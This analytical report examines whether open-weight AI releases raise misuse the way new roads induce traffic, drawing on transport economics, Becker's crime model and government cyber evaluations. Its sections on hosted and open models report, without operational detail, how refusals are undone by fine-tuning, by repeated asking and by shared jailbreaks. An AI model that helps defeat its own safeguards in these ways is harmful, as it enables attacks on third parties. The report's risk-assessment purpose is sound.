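# Latent demand for AI misuse: does removing barriers to access produce harm as new roads produce traffic?

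## What holds back the misuse of AI, and what open release removes

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people, for instance by breaking into computers, running frauds, making sexual images of someone without consent, spreading propaganda or preparing a weapon. The amount of misuse depends on how many people want to do such things and how hard it is to try. Trying becomes easier whenever a developer publishes a powerful model that anyone can download. Transport economists study a similar problem when a city widens a road. Some of the new traffic comes from trips that people already wanted to make but had put off, and some from trips that nobody would have thought of without the wider road. The question for AI is whether easier access increases misuse in the same way, and by how much.

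In a hypothetical case, a small firm dismisses its bookkeeper. She is angry and thinks about using a colleague's password, which still works, to get into the company network and encrypt every file. She has read that AI systems can do this sort of thing, but she does nothing.

Price is a minor reason. In a July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found that one long attempt to attack a simulated company network with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Skill matters more, because AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the same attack, and the bookkeeper would not know how to set a model to work on it or tell whether it was making progress. The model may also refuse, since developers train their models to decline harmful requests.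 If she found a wording that worked, the company running the model could still notice, and her account has her name and card number on it.

Her plan needs no physical materials. Someone who wanted to spread a disease would need a laboratory and probably DNA made to order, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists screening DNA orders and checking customers among the defences against such attacks. The last restraint is fear of arrest, which is reasonable in her case because the police would look first at an employee who had just lost her job.

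Access friction means everything that hinders or deters a misuse of AI, namely the money, time and skill it takes, the safeguards against it and the risk of arrest. Often only one of these actually stops a person, and that one is the binding barrier. If the bookkeeper fears prison above all, that fear is her binding barrier, and a cheaper or less restricted model won't change what she does.

### Safeguards, marginal risk and uplift

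Safeguards are measures a developer takes to keep a model from helping with harm. Refusal training is built into the model. Most other safeguards are outside it: classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of abuse), account monitoring, bans and identity checks.

Marginal risk is the extra harm that follows from releasing a model, beyond what existing tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step framework for assessing it. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The next two steps are to describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to that risk. The analyst then assesses how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and finally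 states what remains uncertain or assumed. At the fourth step, an analyst would find no added risk in a model that recites biological facts already on Wikipedia, but would find some in a model that users can adapt to make sexual images of a particular person.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They provisionally judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. Their judgment on software flaws was based on the models of early 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

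How much an open model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what it is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts an earlier policy brief by the same group, which offered two baselines, closed models that only their developers can run and technologies that predate AI models. A strong open model may make misuse much easier than a search engine does, but only a little easier than a closed model whose safeguards a determined user can talk their way past. The US government adopted this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which concluded that the evidence at the time was not enough to justify restrictions on open models or to rule them out for the future.

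Uplift is a narrower idea. It is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system compared with the best tools available without it. Researchers can estimate it by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Two early studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. Those results are now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Uplift concerns one person's abilities, while marginal risk also depends on how many people use the new ability and how well others defend themselves. A model that gives large uplift could still lead to little harm if very few people wanted to use the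 ability.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Whoever holds the file controls how the model is used.

With hosted access, the file stays on computers that the developer controls. A user opens an account and sends a request, and the developer's computers run the model and return only the answer. The developer can intervene at every stage. It can ask for identification at the start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models best at exploiting software flaws. The developer can also run classifiers on both the request and the answer. Afterwards it can search its records, ban the account, repair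 a safeguard that someone has learned to evade, or withdraw the model. These controls can fail, since users share wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to drop its refusals. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and alter. Requests no longer pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can't screen them with classifiers, record them or ban users. The model keeps its refusal training, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour the user wants. AISI's testers did not need to fine-tune DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When it refused some of their test tasks, they asked again until it complied. Not every user needs the skill to fine-tune, because, as NTIA points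 out, one person can remove the safeguards and distribute the altered copy. The bookkeeper would then need only to find it.

Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against the Claude models made by Anthropic, which published the comparison and competes with Z.ai. Government testers, however, found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had scheduled for open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

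| What stands in the way | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fees for each use | Cost of hardware or rented computing, often lower |
| Skill | Enough to direct the model | The same, plus enough to install and run it |
| Refusals | Developer can strengthen them | User can remove them |
| Monitoring and bans | In force | Gone, unless a hosting company steps in |
| Physical materials | Still needed | Still needed |
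| Fear of arrest | Remains, and the developer holds a record | Remains, but the developer holds no record |

Hosting companies could still limit some misuse after a model is openly released. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so most users would have to rent machines or use a company that runs the model for them. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosts know which models they are running and could cooperate with developers on some monitoring. Many image generators, however, are small enough to run on a phone or laptop without a host.

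Release is also permanent. A developer that changes its mind can ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take the file down, but existing copies remain and their owners can share them. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. A licence may forbid harmful use, but someone planning a crime can ignore it. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". A developer can fix a weak safeguard for every user of a hosted model at once, but it cannot fix copies that people have downloaded. Hospitals and banks value this independence from the developer because it lets them keep confidential data on their own machines.

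### How far open models trail closed ones

The barriers that an open release removes also depend on how capable the model is. The most capable models have consistently been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. AISI treats the delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

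Its July 2026 study used two kinds of test to measure the delay for cyberattacks. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from beginner's work to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. The second used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from first entry to final goal without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a larger version of the bookkeeper's plan, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, and starts with the intruder already inside.

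Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges and none of them contained active defenders. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

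A newer estimate is six to seven months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a note from the research group Epoch AI on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores on Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for its GPT-5.5 from April. Epoch appears to count back from October, when the newsletter came out, whereas AISI counted from one release to the other, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again. GLM-5.3's weights appeared in August, so AISI's method would put it about five months behind GPT-5.4. Some scores on the index also rest on only a few tests.

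Closed models have meanwhile improved. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved a harder range on every run they completed. That range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

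The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards in both tests, so the lag in months compares the models' abilities. A person whom the safeguards stop never had access to the closed model's abilities, so the best open-weight model may be the best model the bookkeeper can get. A skilled criminal who can already jailbreak a closed model may gain little from the same release except a lower bill. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

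### Three answers

People disagree about whether misuse rises after such a release, partly because it is poorly counted. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-assisted fraud and sexual imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. People tend to give one of three answers, and each could be right about a different kind of misuse.

One explanation is that lack of access limits misuse. On this view, many people, like the bookkeeper, have a motive but no means. Some of them will act once they have the means, so misuse should rise after each major release. Fasano and colleagues take a similar position, judging that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic had earlier restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders out of the same concern.

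Others would say that misuse is limited by the number of people who want to do harm. Very few dismissed employees are motivated enough to try to wreck a company's network, and those who are have long had free tools such as Metasploit, a program for testing how well a network resists attack. On this view, a new model mostly gives existing offenders a different tool, and total harm barely changes.

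The remaining answer is that misuse is limited by some other barrier, which AI does not remove. The bookkeeper, for example, could have a free, capable and compliant model and still risk being caught, because the police would visit her first. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses an attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal would still have to put such a page online and bring victims to it, so finding the flaw is only one of several steps. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked, but became nervous about that judgement after a run of serious software flaws was revealed in October 2026. If this answer is right, attempts may multiply after a release while completed harms do not, until something removes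 the remaining barrier too.

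## How new roads produce traffic

The comparison between misuse and traffic rests on the observation, about a century old, that new roads produce traffic. Goodwin (2006), in *Induced traffic again. And again. And again*, traces it to 1925, when a new section of the Great West Road opened in London. Bressey, who co-wrote a 1937 highway survey, saw the road as an example of "the remarkable manner in which new roads generate new traffic". British researchers forgot the idea, then rediscovered it in 1958 and again in 1963.

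### The price of a trip

The generalised cost of a drive is the total of its fuel, time, wear on the car, any toll, and the risk of arriving late, expressed in one unit, usually money. Suppose a rush-hour drive across a city takes 40 minutes, the driver values an hour at $15, and fuel and wear come to $4. The time is worth $10, so the generalised cost is $14.

Many people might make that drive on a given evening, and the trip is worth more to some than to others. The demand curve gives the number of trips people would make at each generalised cost. A nurse due on shift would drive at any cost up to $50, and someone who would like to see a friend would drive at any cost up to $12. At $14, the nurse drives and the other person stays at home. Their visit is latent demand, because they already want to make it and only the cost stops them.

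The cost in turn depends on the traffic, since each additional car slows the others. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, write the resulting balance as

P(Q) = C(R, Q) / Q

Here Q is the total distance that vehicles drive, R is the length of road lanes in the city, P(Q) is the value of the last kilometre driven to the person who drives it, and C(R, Q) is the total cost of driving. Traffic settles at the level where the value of that last kilometre equals the average cost of a kilometre. If there were less traffic, the average cost would be low enough to attract another driver, and if there were more, someone would stop driving.

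Now the city widens the road. If nobody changed their plans, the drive would take 28 minutes and cost $11. But the woman now drives to see her friend, other people make new trips too, and the added traffic slows the drive to 30 minutes, or $11.50. A man with an errand worth $11.20 still stays at home, and traffic stops growing. The drive is faster than it was before the widening, but slower than the 28 minutes an engineer would have predicted by assuming that traffic stayed the same.

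People travel more when a new road makes trips faster or easier, so extra lanes on an empty road attract nobody. *Assessing induced road traffic demand in New Zealand* (Byett, Laird and colleagues, 2024), a review for the country's transport agency, gives examples of a small improvement and a large one. Near Carlisle in England, engineers turned 9 kilometres of dual carriageway into a three-lane motorway, which saved drivers between 31 and 47 seconds. Five years later, the highways agency could detect no effect on traffic. In the Outer Hebrides, off Scotland, a causeway to the small island of Eriskay replaced a poor ferry, and traffic grew by a factor of 25. Some of that was through traffic, because the causeway completed a route along the whole island chain.

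### A widened road, year by year

In the first weeks after the city opens its new lanes, most of the additional rush-hour traffic comes from people who were already making the trip. Drivers who had used back streets return to the main road. People who used to leave at six to avoid the queue now leave at seven, and some bus passengers go back to their cars. The American economist Anthony Downs called this triple convergence, because drivers arrive from other routes, hours and modes of transport.

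Researchers asked drivers about such changes after two English roads, the Rochester Way Relief Road and the York Northern Bypass, opened in 1988. Byett and colleagues report that changing route was the most common response, at 97 and 90 per cent, followed by changing the time of travel, at 24 and 30 per cent. New trips came to 10 and 12 per cent. These would include the visit to the friend or, in an example from Litman's *Generated Traffic and Induced Travel* (2025), dinner at a downtown restaurant instead of something from the local deli.

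Over the following years, people change where they live and how they travel. A family that wants to live within 40 minutes of work can look at houses much farther out. Developers build estates and retail parks near the junctions, and residents have to drive to shops they might once have walked to. Buses lose passengers, the operator cuts the service, and more people buy cars. Baum-Snow, cited by Byett and colleagues, estimated that each new interstate highway through the centre of an American city reduced the centre's population by about 18 per cent. Dutch researchers found no such sprawl in the Netherlands, where planners tightly control building at the edge of cities.

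Most of the extra traffic comes early. Byett and colleagues used a statistical model of Spanish regions to calculate that 57 per cent of the eventual increase appeared within a year and almost 99 per cent within five. That path is smooth partly because of the form of the model. The Øresund crossing between Copenhagen and Malmö changed where people lived and worked, and its traffic kept growing for about eight years.

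Economists describe the early response as a movement along the demand curve. The woman wants to see her friend as much as before, but the trip has become easier. Litman describes the later changes as an outward shift of the curve itself, because people who live in the new suburb want more car trips at any given travel time and expense. Byett and colleagues draw a separate long-run curve, flatter than the short-run one, and treat moving house as a slow response to easier travel. Both approaches can give the same traffic forecast, but the difference matters if travel later becomes harder again. The woman would then stay at home, but the suburb would still be there, and its residents would still need to drive.

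### Competing names

Transport researchers have never agreed on what to call these effects. Litman defines "generated traffic" as every additional peak-hour trip on an improved road, including trips moved from other hours and routes. Litman's "induced travel" covers only increases in the total distance driven. Van Vuren (2023), in *Induced demand or induced traffic*, uses "induced traffic" for the broad category and "induced demand" for travel that nobody previously undertook in any form. New Zealand's official appraisal manual also limits induced demand to entirely new trips. Byett and colleagues consider that too narrow, since a longer drive for the same errand adds traffic too. Stanley and Hensher (2025), in an encyclopedia entry titled *Induced demand*, put all the changes in one category. According to *New findings in the Netherlands about induced demand* (2015), researchers even use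 "latent demand" for the whole phenomenon.

The choice of words has affected policy. In 2023 a draft British policy statement on national road and rail networks described the evidence for induced demand as limited. Van Vuren called that misleading but not necessarily wrong, because there is little evidence of wholly new demand but plenty that new roads fill up.

This report sorts the extra traffic by what the traveller wanted beforehand. Diverted demand is a trip that would have happened anyway and has moved to the new road. Latent demand, as with the visit to the friend, is a trip that someone already wanted to make and would have made if it had been quicker or less expensive. Generated demand is a trip that someone came to want only because the road made it easy, visible or normal, such as a weekly drive to a retail park that developers built beside the junction. "Induced traffic" here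 means all the extra driving that results from a road, whatever the motive. One journey can combine two kinds of demand. If a man drives to a cheaper supermarket across town instead of the shop nearby, his shopping trip is diverted, but the extra kilometres are latent demand because he already wanted lower prices.

Traffic counts cannot separate latent from generated demand. A sensor in the road registers one more car whether the driver had wanted to make the trip for years or thought of it that morning. Timing gives only a rough clue, because latent demand can be slow to appear. A couple who had wanted a house in the country for a decade might buy one five years after the road opened, and their commute would still be latent demand. Even the survey category "new trip" mixes the two, because the interviewers did not establish what people had wanted before. To tell them apart, a researcher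 would have to ask people before the road opened which trips they were putting off, and then see which of those trips they made.

Traffic counts do not reliably identify diverted demand either, because they show an increase in cars but not its cause. Van Vuren mentions a study in Amsterdam where most of the change came from drivers switching their departure times, and one in Manchester where it came mainly from people choosing new destinations.

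### From Downs's law to the British inquiry

*The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion* (Downs, 1962) states that on urban commuter expressways, peak-hour congestion rises to meet maximum capacity. Downs derived the law from a model of commuters' choices, and applied the model to a city where everyone drives, a city with buses and a city with trains on their own tracks. The law doesn't distinguish commuters who have changed route from those who would otherwise not have travelled.

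British officials long held that new roads created few new trips. By the early 1990s many more roads were congested, and the government asked its Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) to re-examine the question. The committee reported in December 1994. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the report was consistent with the view that entirely new trips were few (Hansard, 1994). But he accepted that total traffic could rise by more than his department's methods allowed for, because people changed where and when they travelled. The department began to recheck every national road scheme then in planning. SACTRA had warned that leaving out even a little induced traffic could make a scheme look more valuable than it was.

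Measuring the effect requires an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each one per cent change in another. Litman reports that SACTRA put the elasticity of traffic with respect to travel time at −0.5 in the short term and −1.0 in the long term. A road that cuts journey times by 20 per cent would carry about 10 per cent more traffic at first and about 20 per cent more in the long term. At −1.0, drivers as a group use nearly all the time they save to drive more. Mawhinney told Parliament that there was too little evidence to support any such simple rule.

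Much of the evidence came from Phil Goodwin's *Empirical evidence on induced traffic* (1996). Goodwin combined studies of fuel costs and the value of time with traffic counts from 151 road improvements, and concluded that an average improvement had added 10 per cent to traffic in the short term and 20 per cent in the long term. Some schemes probably added twice as much. Much of the extra traffic appeared on the older roads that the new ones were supposed to relieve. Such comparisons can mislead because they depend on a forecast of traffic without the road. If incomes grow faster than forecast, people drive more everywhere, and some of that extra driving is wrongly attributed to the road.

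### Roads also follow traffic

A second difficulty is that governments build roads where they expect growth. A city that is about to grow gets new lanes, and the growth brings more cars. A researcher who compares cities would then find more traffic in those with more road, even if the new lanes had caused none of it.

Cervero and Hansen tried to estimate both how much new lanes increase driving and how much driving leads to new lanes. Access Magazine's *Induced travel studies inducing bad investments* reports that in the 34 counties they studied, 10 per cent more lane capacity went with 6 per cent more driving in the near term. Litman gives their estimate of the reverse effect as about 3.3 per cent more lanes for every 10 per cent more traffic. Simpler comparisons may therefore overstate induced traffic, because some roads are built in response to demand.

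To remove that effect, a researcher needs an instrument, a variable that influences how many roads a city has but has no other connection to how much people drive there today. Cervero and Hansen used about 20 instruments describing politics and physical geography. Duranton and Turner object that some of these don't meet this condition because a city's climate, for instance, affects both where engineers build and how much people want to drive.

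Duranton and Turner's own study covered interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated

ln(traffic) = A + ρ ln(lane-kilometres) + controls + error

where the controls include population and geography. Because both quantities are in logarithms, ρ is the elasticity of traffic with respect to road capacity. Comparing cities with one another gave 0.86. Comparing changes within each city from one decade to the next gave 1.00, and this removes any lasting difference between cities, such as a mild climate. It doesn't remove the possibility that governments add lanes in the same decade in which a city booms.

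For that, Duranton and Turner used maps of exploring expeditions' routes from 1835 to 1850, the main railways of 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. All three help predict where highways run today, because engineers often followed the same passes and valleys or built over abandoned track. Nobody who drew those routes could have anticipated commuting in the 1990s. The 1947 plan needs the most care, because it gave more highway to big cities, where people drive more in total anyway. The argument therefore holds only when the comparison allows for population. The planners wanted to connect the population centres of the time, and Duranton and Turner found no link between the planned mileage and how fast cities were growing in those years.

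Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate of the elasticity, which uses all three instruments, is 1.03. Used alone, the plan gives 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the expeditions 0.75, though the expeditions have a weaker link to modern roads and their estimate has a wide margin of error. Surprisingly, correcting for reverse causation raised the estimate. The correction should have lowered it if governments had been building mainly for growing cities. Duranton and Turner infer that new lanes went disproportionately to places with less demand for driving, which fits their earlier finding that cities built more road after losing jobs.

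An elasticity of one means that traffic grows in proportion to the road, so each lane ends up about as crowded as before. If far more people make the drive even though it is as slow as ever, many of the new trips must already have been almost worth the time they took, which means the long-run demand curve is nearly flat. Consistent with this, Duranton and Turner found that providing more buses had no measurable effect on traffic, because other drivers take the place of those who switch to the bus.

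### Where the extra traffic came from

Duranton and Turner then tried to identify the sources of the new driving. In their calculation, a 10 per cent extension of a city's interstates raises traffic on them by 10.3 per cent. Truck traffic rises by about 23 per cent. Since trucks make up 13 per cent of the traffic, they contribute 3 percentage points, or 29 per cent of the increase. A lower estimate of the truck response puts their share at 19 per cent. The range for residents is wide because the household survey did not record which roads people used. The right-hand column sorts the sources by the terms adopted above.

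| Source of new interstate traffic | Share of the increase | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 19–29% | Latent, generated, or diverted from other cities |
| More driving by households | 9–39% | Latent or generated |
| People moving to the city | 5–21% | Largely diverted from other cities |
| Other roads in the same city | 0–10% | Diverted |

The four sources account for the whole increase only if each one is at the top of its range. If each is at the bottom, together they account for about a third of it.

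Byett and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They argue that less traffic elsewhere in the state or country could offset up to half of the new traffic, because the people who moved to the city would have driven somewhere else and much of the freight might have gone to other warehouses. Noland, whom they cite, also found an elasticity of about one for American cities but attributed only 28 per cent of the additional traffic to the roads and the rest to population changes.

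Estimates for larger areas are much lower. Byett and colleagues report elasticities of about 0.24 for all roads in American states, around 0.3 for Spanish regions and 0.2 for all roads in the Netherlands. A 2024 study by Mamkhezri and Khezri, which Litman summarises, put the figure for American states at 0.28. These elasticities are still above zero, so new roads do more than move traffic between cities. The estimates for whole states are also lower partly because states contain many quiet rural roads, where a new lane saves little time. RAND's *A review of induced travel demand* stresses that the measured effect depends on the area and period studied.

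Elasticities outside the United States vary widely. Two Japanese estimates are 1.24 and 1.3. A study of European cities found an elasticity of up to 2.0 where highways were free but about 0.3 where drivers paid tolls, and an existing rail or metro network cut the effect by almost half. In Budapest, where public transport carries about half of all travel, the elasticity for new capacity across the Danube was 0.5. Figures above one mean that new lanes carry more traffic than the average existing lane. Byett and colleagues suggest that governments may have built only where they expected heavy use, so reverse causation may still inflate some of these estimates.

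Some new roads appear only to reroute existing traffic. England's highways agency examined 71 schemes, mostly between towns, and found that in 76 per cent of them drivers had only changed route. Critics reply that the forecast growth in traffic might not have happened without the roads. In New Zealand, Byett and colleagues found hardly any direct evidence of induced traffic. A tolled motorway north of Auckland saved drivers an average of 14.5 minutes on weekdays, and its evaluators saw no induced traffic, though the toll would have offset part of the benefit. Byett and colleagues conclude from the theory and the foreign studies that new roads probably induce traffic in New Zealand too.

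### What a tenth more road leaves of the relief

A hypothetical city illustrates what these elasticities mean. It has 1,000 lane-kilometres of highway, on which people drive 10 million kilometres a day, so each kilometre of lane carries 10,000 vehicles daily on average. The city then adds 100 lane-kilometres, an increase of 10 per cent.

| Elasticity of traffic to capacity | Daily traffic afterwards | Vehicles per lane | Share of the relief that remains |
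|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody changes plans) | 10.0 million km | 9,091 | All |
| 0.3 | 10.3 million km | 9,364 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 11.0 million km | 10,000 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the highways end up 6.4 per cent less crowded, while a planner who ignored induced traffic would have predicted 9.1 per cent. At 1.0, they eventually become exactly as crowded as before. Byett and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 per cent of the response comes in the first year. At that point, traffic would be 10.6 million kilometres a day and 40 per cent of the relief would remain, so anyone who evaluated the project then would judge it a partial success. Metz, whom Litman cites, found that two to three years after London's M25 was expanded, traffic had risen by up to 23 per cent and was moving no faster.

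Crowding only approximates delay. On a road near capacity, a few per cent fewer cars can shorten the queue considerably, so the relief that remains at 0.3 may help drivers more than the percentage suggests.

A road that fills up again can still be useful. Byett and colleagues point out that the benefits disappear entirely only if drivers on other roads and passengers on buses and trains also gain nothing, which rarely happens. But the new trips are worth less than the old ones. On the widened road described earlier, the cost of the drive fell from $14 to $11.50, so the nurse gains $2.50 every evening. The woman who drives to see her friend values the trip at $12, so she gains 50 cents. Since new trips are worth somewhere between the old cost and the new one, economists usually credit them with half the saving, here $1.25 on average. This rule of a half works for latent demand, because the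 woman already wanted to see her friend. It does not work for a weekly drive to the retail park that nobody wanted to make until the road was there, because the rule assumes that people's wishes are fixed.

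## A demand curve for misuse, and where the road comparison fails

A driver makes a trip when it is worth more than the time and money it takes. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a founding essay in the economics of crime, applies the same reasoning to offenders. On this view, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Becker thought that people become criminals because what they stand to gain and lose differs from what other people do, even if their basic motives are the same. The theory doesn't require offenders to calculate quickly or to know the exact odds.

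In Becker's model, the value of an offence to the offender is

EU = qU(Y − f) + (1 − q)U(Y)

Here Y is what the offender gets from the act, including any satisfaction, q is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to the gain minus the expected punishment, so a 10 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to $50,000 counts as a cost of $5,000. Becker put the other influences, such as legal income and willingness to break the law, into one catch-all variable. For AI misuse it helps to list the main ones separately. A person acts when

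expected gain > money + time + skill + expected punishment + moral reluctance

with every term in the same unit. Skill means the cost of learning what the act requires or of hiring someone who knows. Safeguards have no term of their own because they work through the others. A refusal costs the user time, and monitoring raises the chance of punishment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that revenge is worth $5,000 to the dismissed bookkeeper and that she has no scruples about it. The attack would cost her $100 in fees and $4,000 in time spent learning. Because the police would visit her first, her expected punishment is equivalent to losing $100,000. A stranger abroad could make $5,000 from the same attack by demanding a ransom. His fees and learning time would be the same, but his expected punishment is equivalent to only $2,000. An open model then cuts the cost of fees and learning from $4,100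 to $200 for both of them. The stranger's total cost falls from $6,100 to $2,200, which is less than the ransom, so he attacks. The bookkeeper still does nothing, because her total cost falls from $104,100 to $100,200 and remains far above the $5,000 that revenge is worth to her.

AI may also lower the expected punishment. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that it will hide clues that investigators rely on, such as reused malicious code, working hours and the way an attacker names files. Halving the chance of conviction could matter more than halving the punishment. The two would have the same effect only on people who are indifferent to risk. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes, which found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment. In his model, this means that they like risk.

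### From one offender to a total

The number of harmful acts that people carry out with or without AI in a year, or realised misuse, is

M = N × s(C) × a × p

*N* is the number of people who want to commit a given kind of misuse. *C* is the total access friction, measured in a single unit. *s*(*C*) is the share of those people whose expected gain, minus moral reluctance, exceeds *C*. Each person in that share makes *a* attempts per year, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The number of successful misuses per year is therefore *M* = *N* × *s*(*C*) × *a* × *p*, and multiplying *M* by the average harm per success gives the total harm per year.

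The share s(C), plotted against C, is a demand curve for misuse. If a release lowers friction from C₀ to C₁, the latent pool is the people who would act at C₁ but do not act at C₀, and its size is N × [s(C₁) − s(C₀)].

| Term | How access to AI can change it | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| N, people with the wish | People hear of a misuse, or see others get away with it, and come to want it | Generated |
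| s(C), share who act | Friction falls, so more of those with the wish go ahead | Latent |
| a, attempts each | Software does the repetitive work, so each offender tries more often | Latent if the offender already wanted to do more, otherwise generated |
| p, chance of success | More of the same attempts succeed | None, since nobody wants or tries anything new |

The table omits diverted demand because it leaves M unchanged, but it can badly mislead anyone who counts crimes by the tool used. If there were 100 attacks a year before a release and 120 afterwards, 90 of them using the new model, only 20 would be additional. The other 70 attacks using the model would have happened anyway, with older tools. Some diverted demand may come from outside computing, since Becker notes evidence that offenders switch between kinds of crime.

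The terms also affect one another. A higher chance of success raises the expected gain, which draws in people who would not have tried when most attempts failed.

The nearest published equivalent is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, and compares nine kinds of cyberattack with and without AI. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the change, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative. A language model playing the part of cybersecurity experts supplied most of the estimates, which cover two levels of AI help, the best available in autumn 2025 and a stronger AI that can reliably do every task in the study's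 two sets of hacking tests. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. The number of attackers corresponds to N × s(C), and people who want to attack but never try rarely leave a record.

Some risk estimates avoid the difficulty by holding the number of attempts constant. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates the danger from a hosted assistant by multiplying the attempts per year, the damage from a success, and a chance of success that depends on how long the offender works. Getting round the safeguards uses up some of that time. The calculation assumes that the same number of people try whether or not the assistant exists, so it covers offenders who become more capable but leaves out anyone who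 becomes an offender because the task got easier. The paper concedes that some of its assumptions are false and argues that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. A cautious value for the number of attempts would have to include the latent pool.

Developers can already measure C in part. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that testers who attack a model's safeguards can now quantify how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. To relate the two, researchers would need to know the shape of s(C).

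### An invented example

The following example, whose numbers are all invented, shows how much the shape matters. Everyone with the wish has a maximum cost that he or she would bear. These maximums follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of people are within a factor of seven or so of the median. If m is the median, the share who act is

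s(C) = 1 − Φ(ln(C/m) / 2)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre.

The median casual person would spend at most 10 units on the misuse, and the median determined person would spend at most 10,000. The misuse takes 10,000 units until a release reduces that to 1,000. On a log scale, the amount required falls from 3.45 to 2.30 standard deviations above the casual group's median.

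| Cost of the act | Casual people who act | Determined people who act |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 0.028% | 50% |
| 9,100 units | 0.033% | 51.9% |
| 1,000 units | 1.07% | 87.5% |

The tenfold cut multiplies the number of casual offenders by about 39 and the number of determined ones by 1.75. Half of the determined people were already acting, so their number could at most double.

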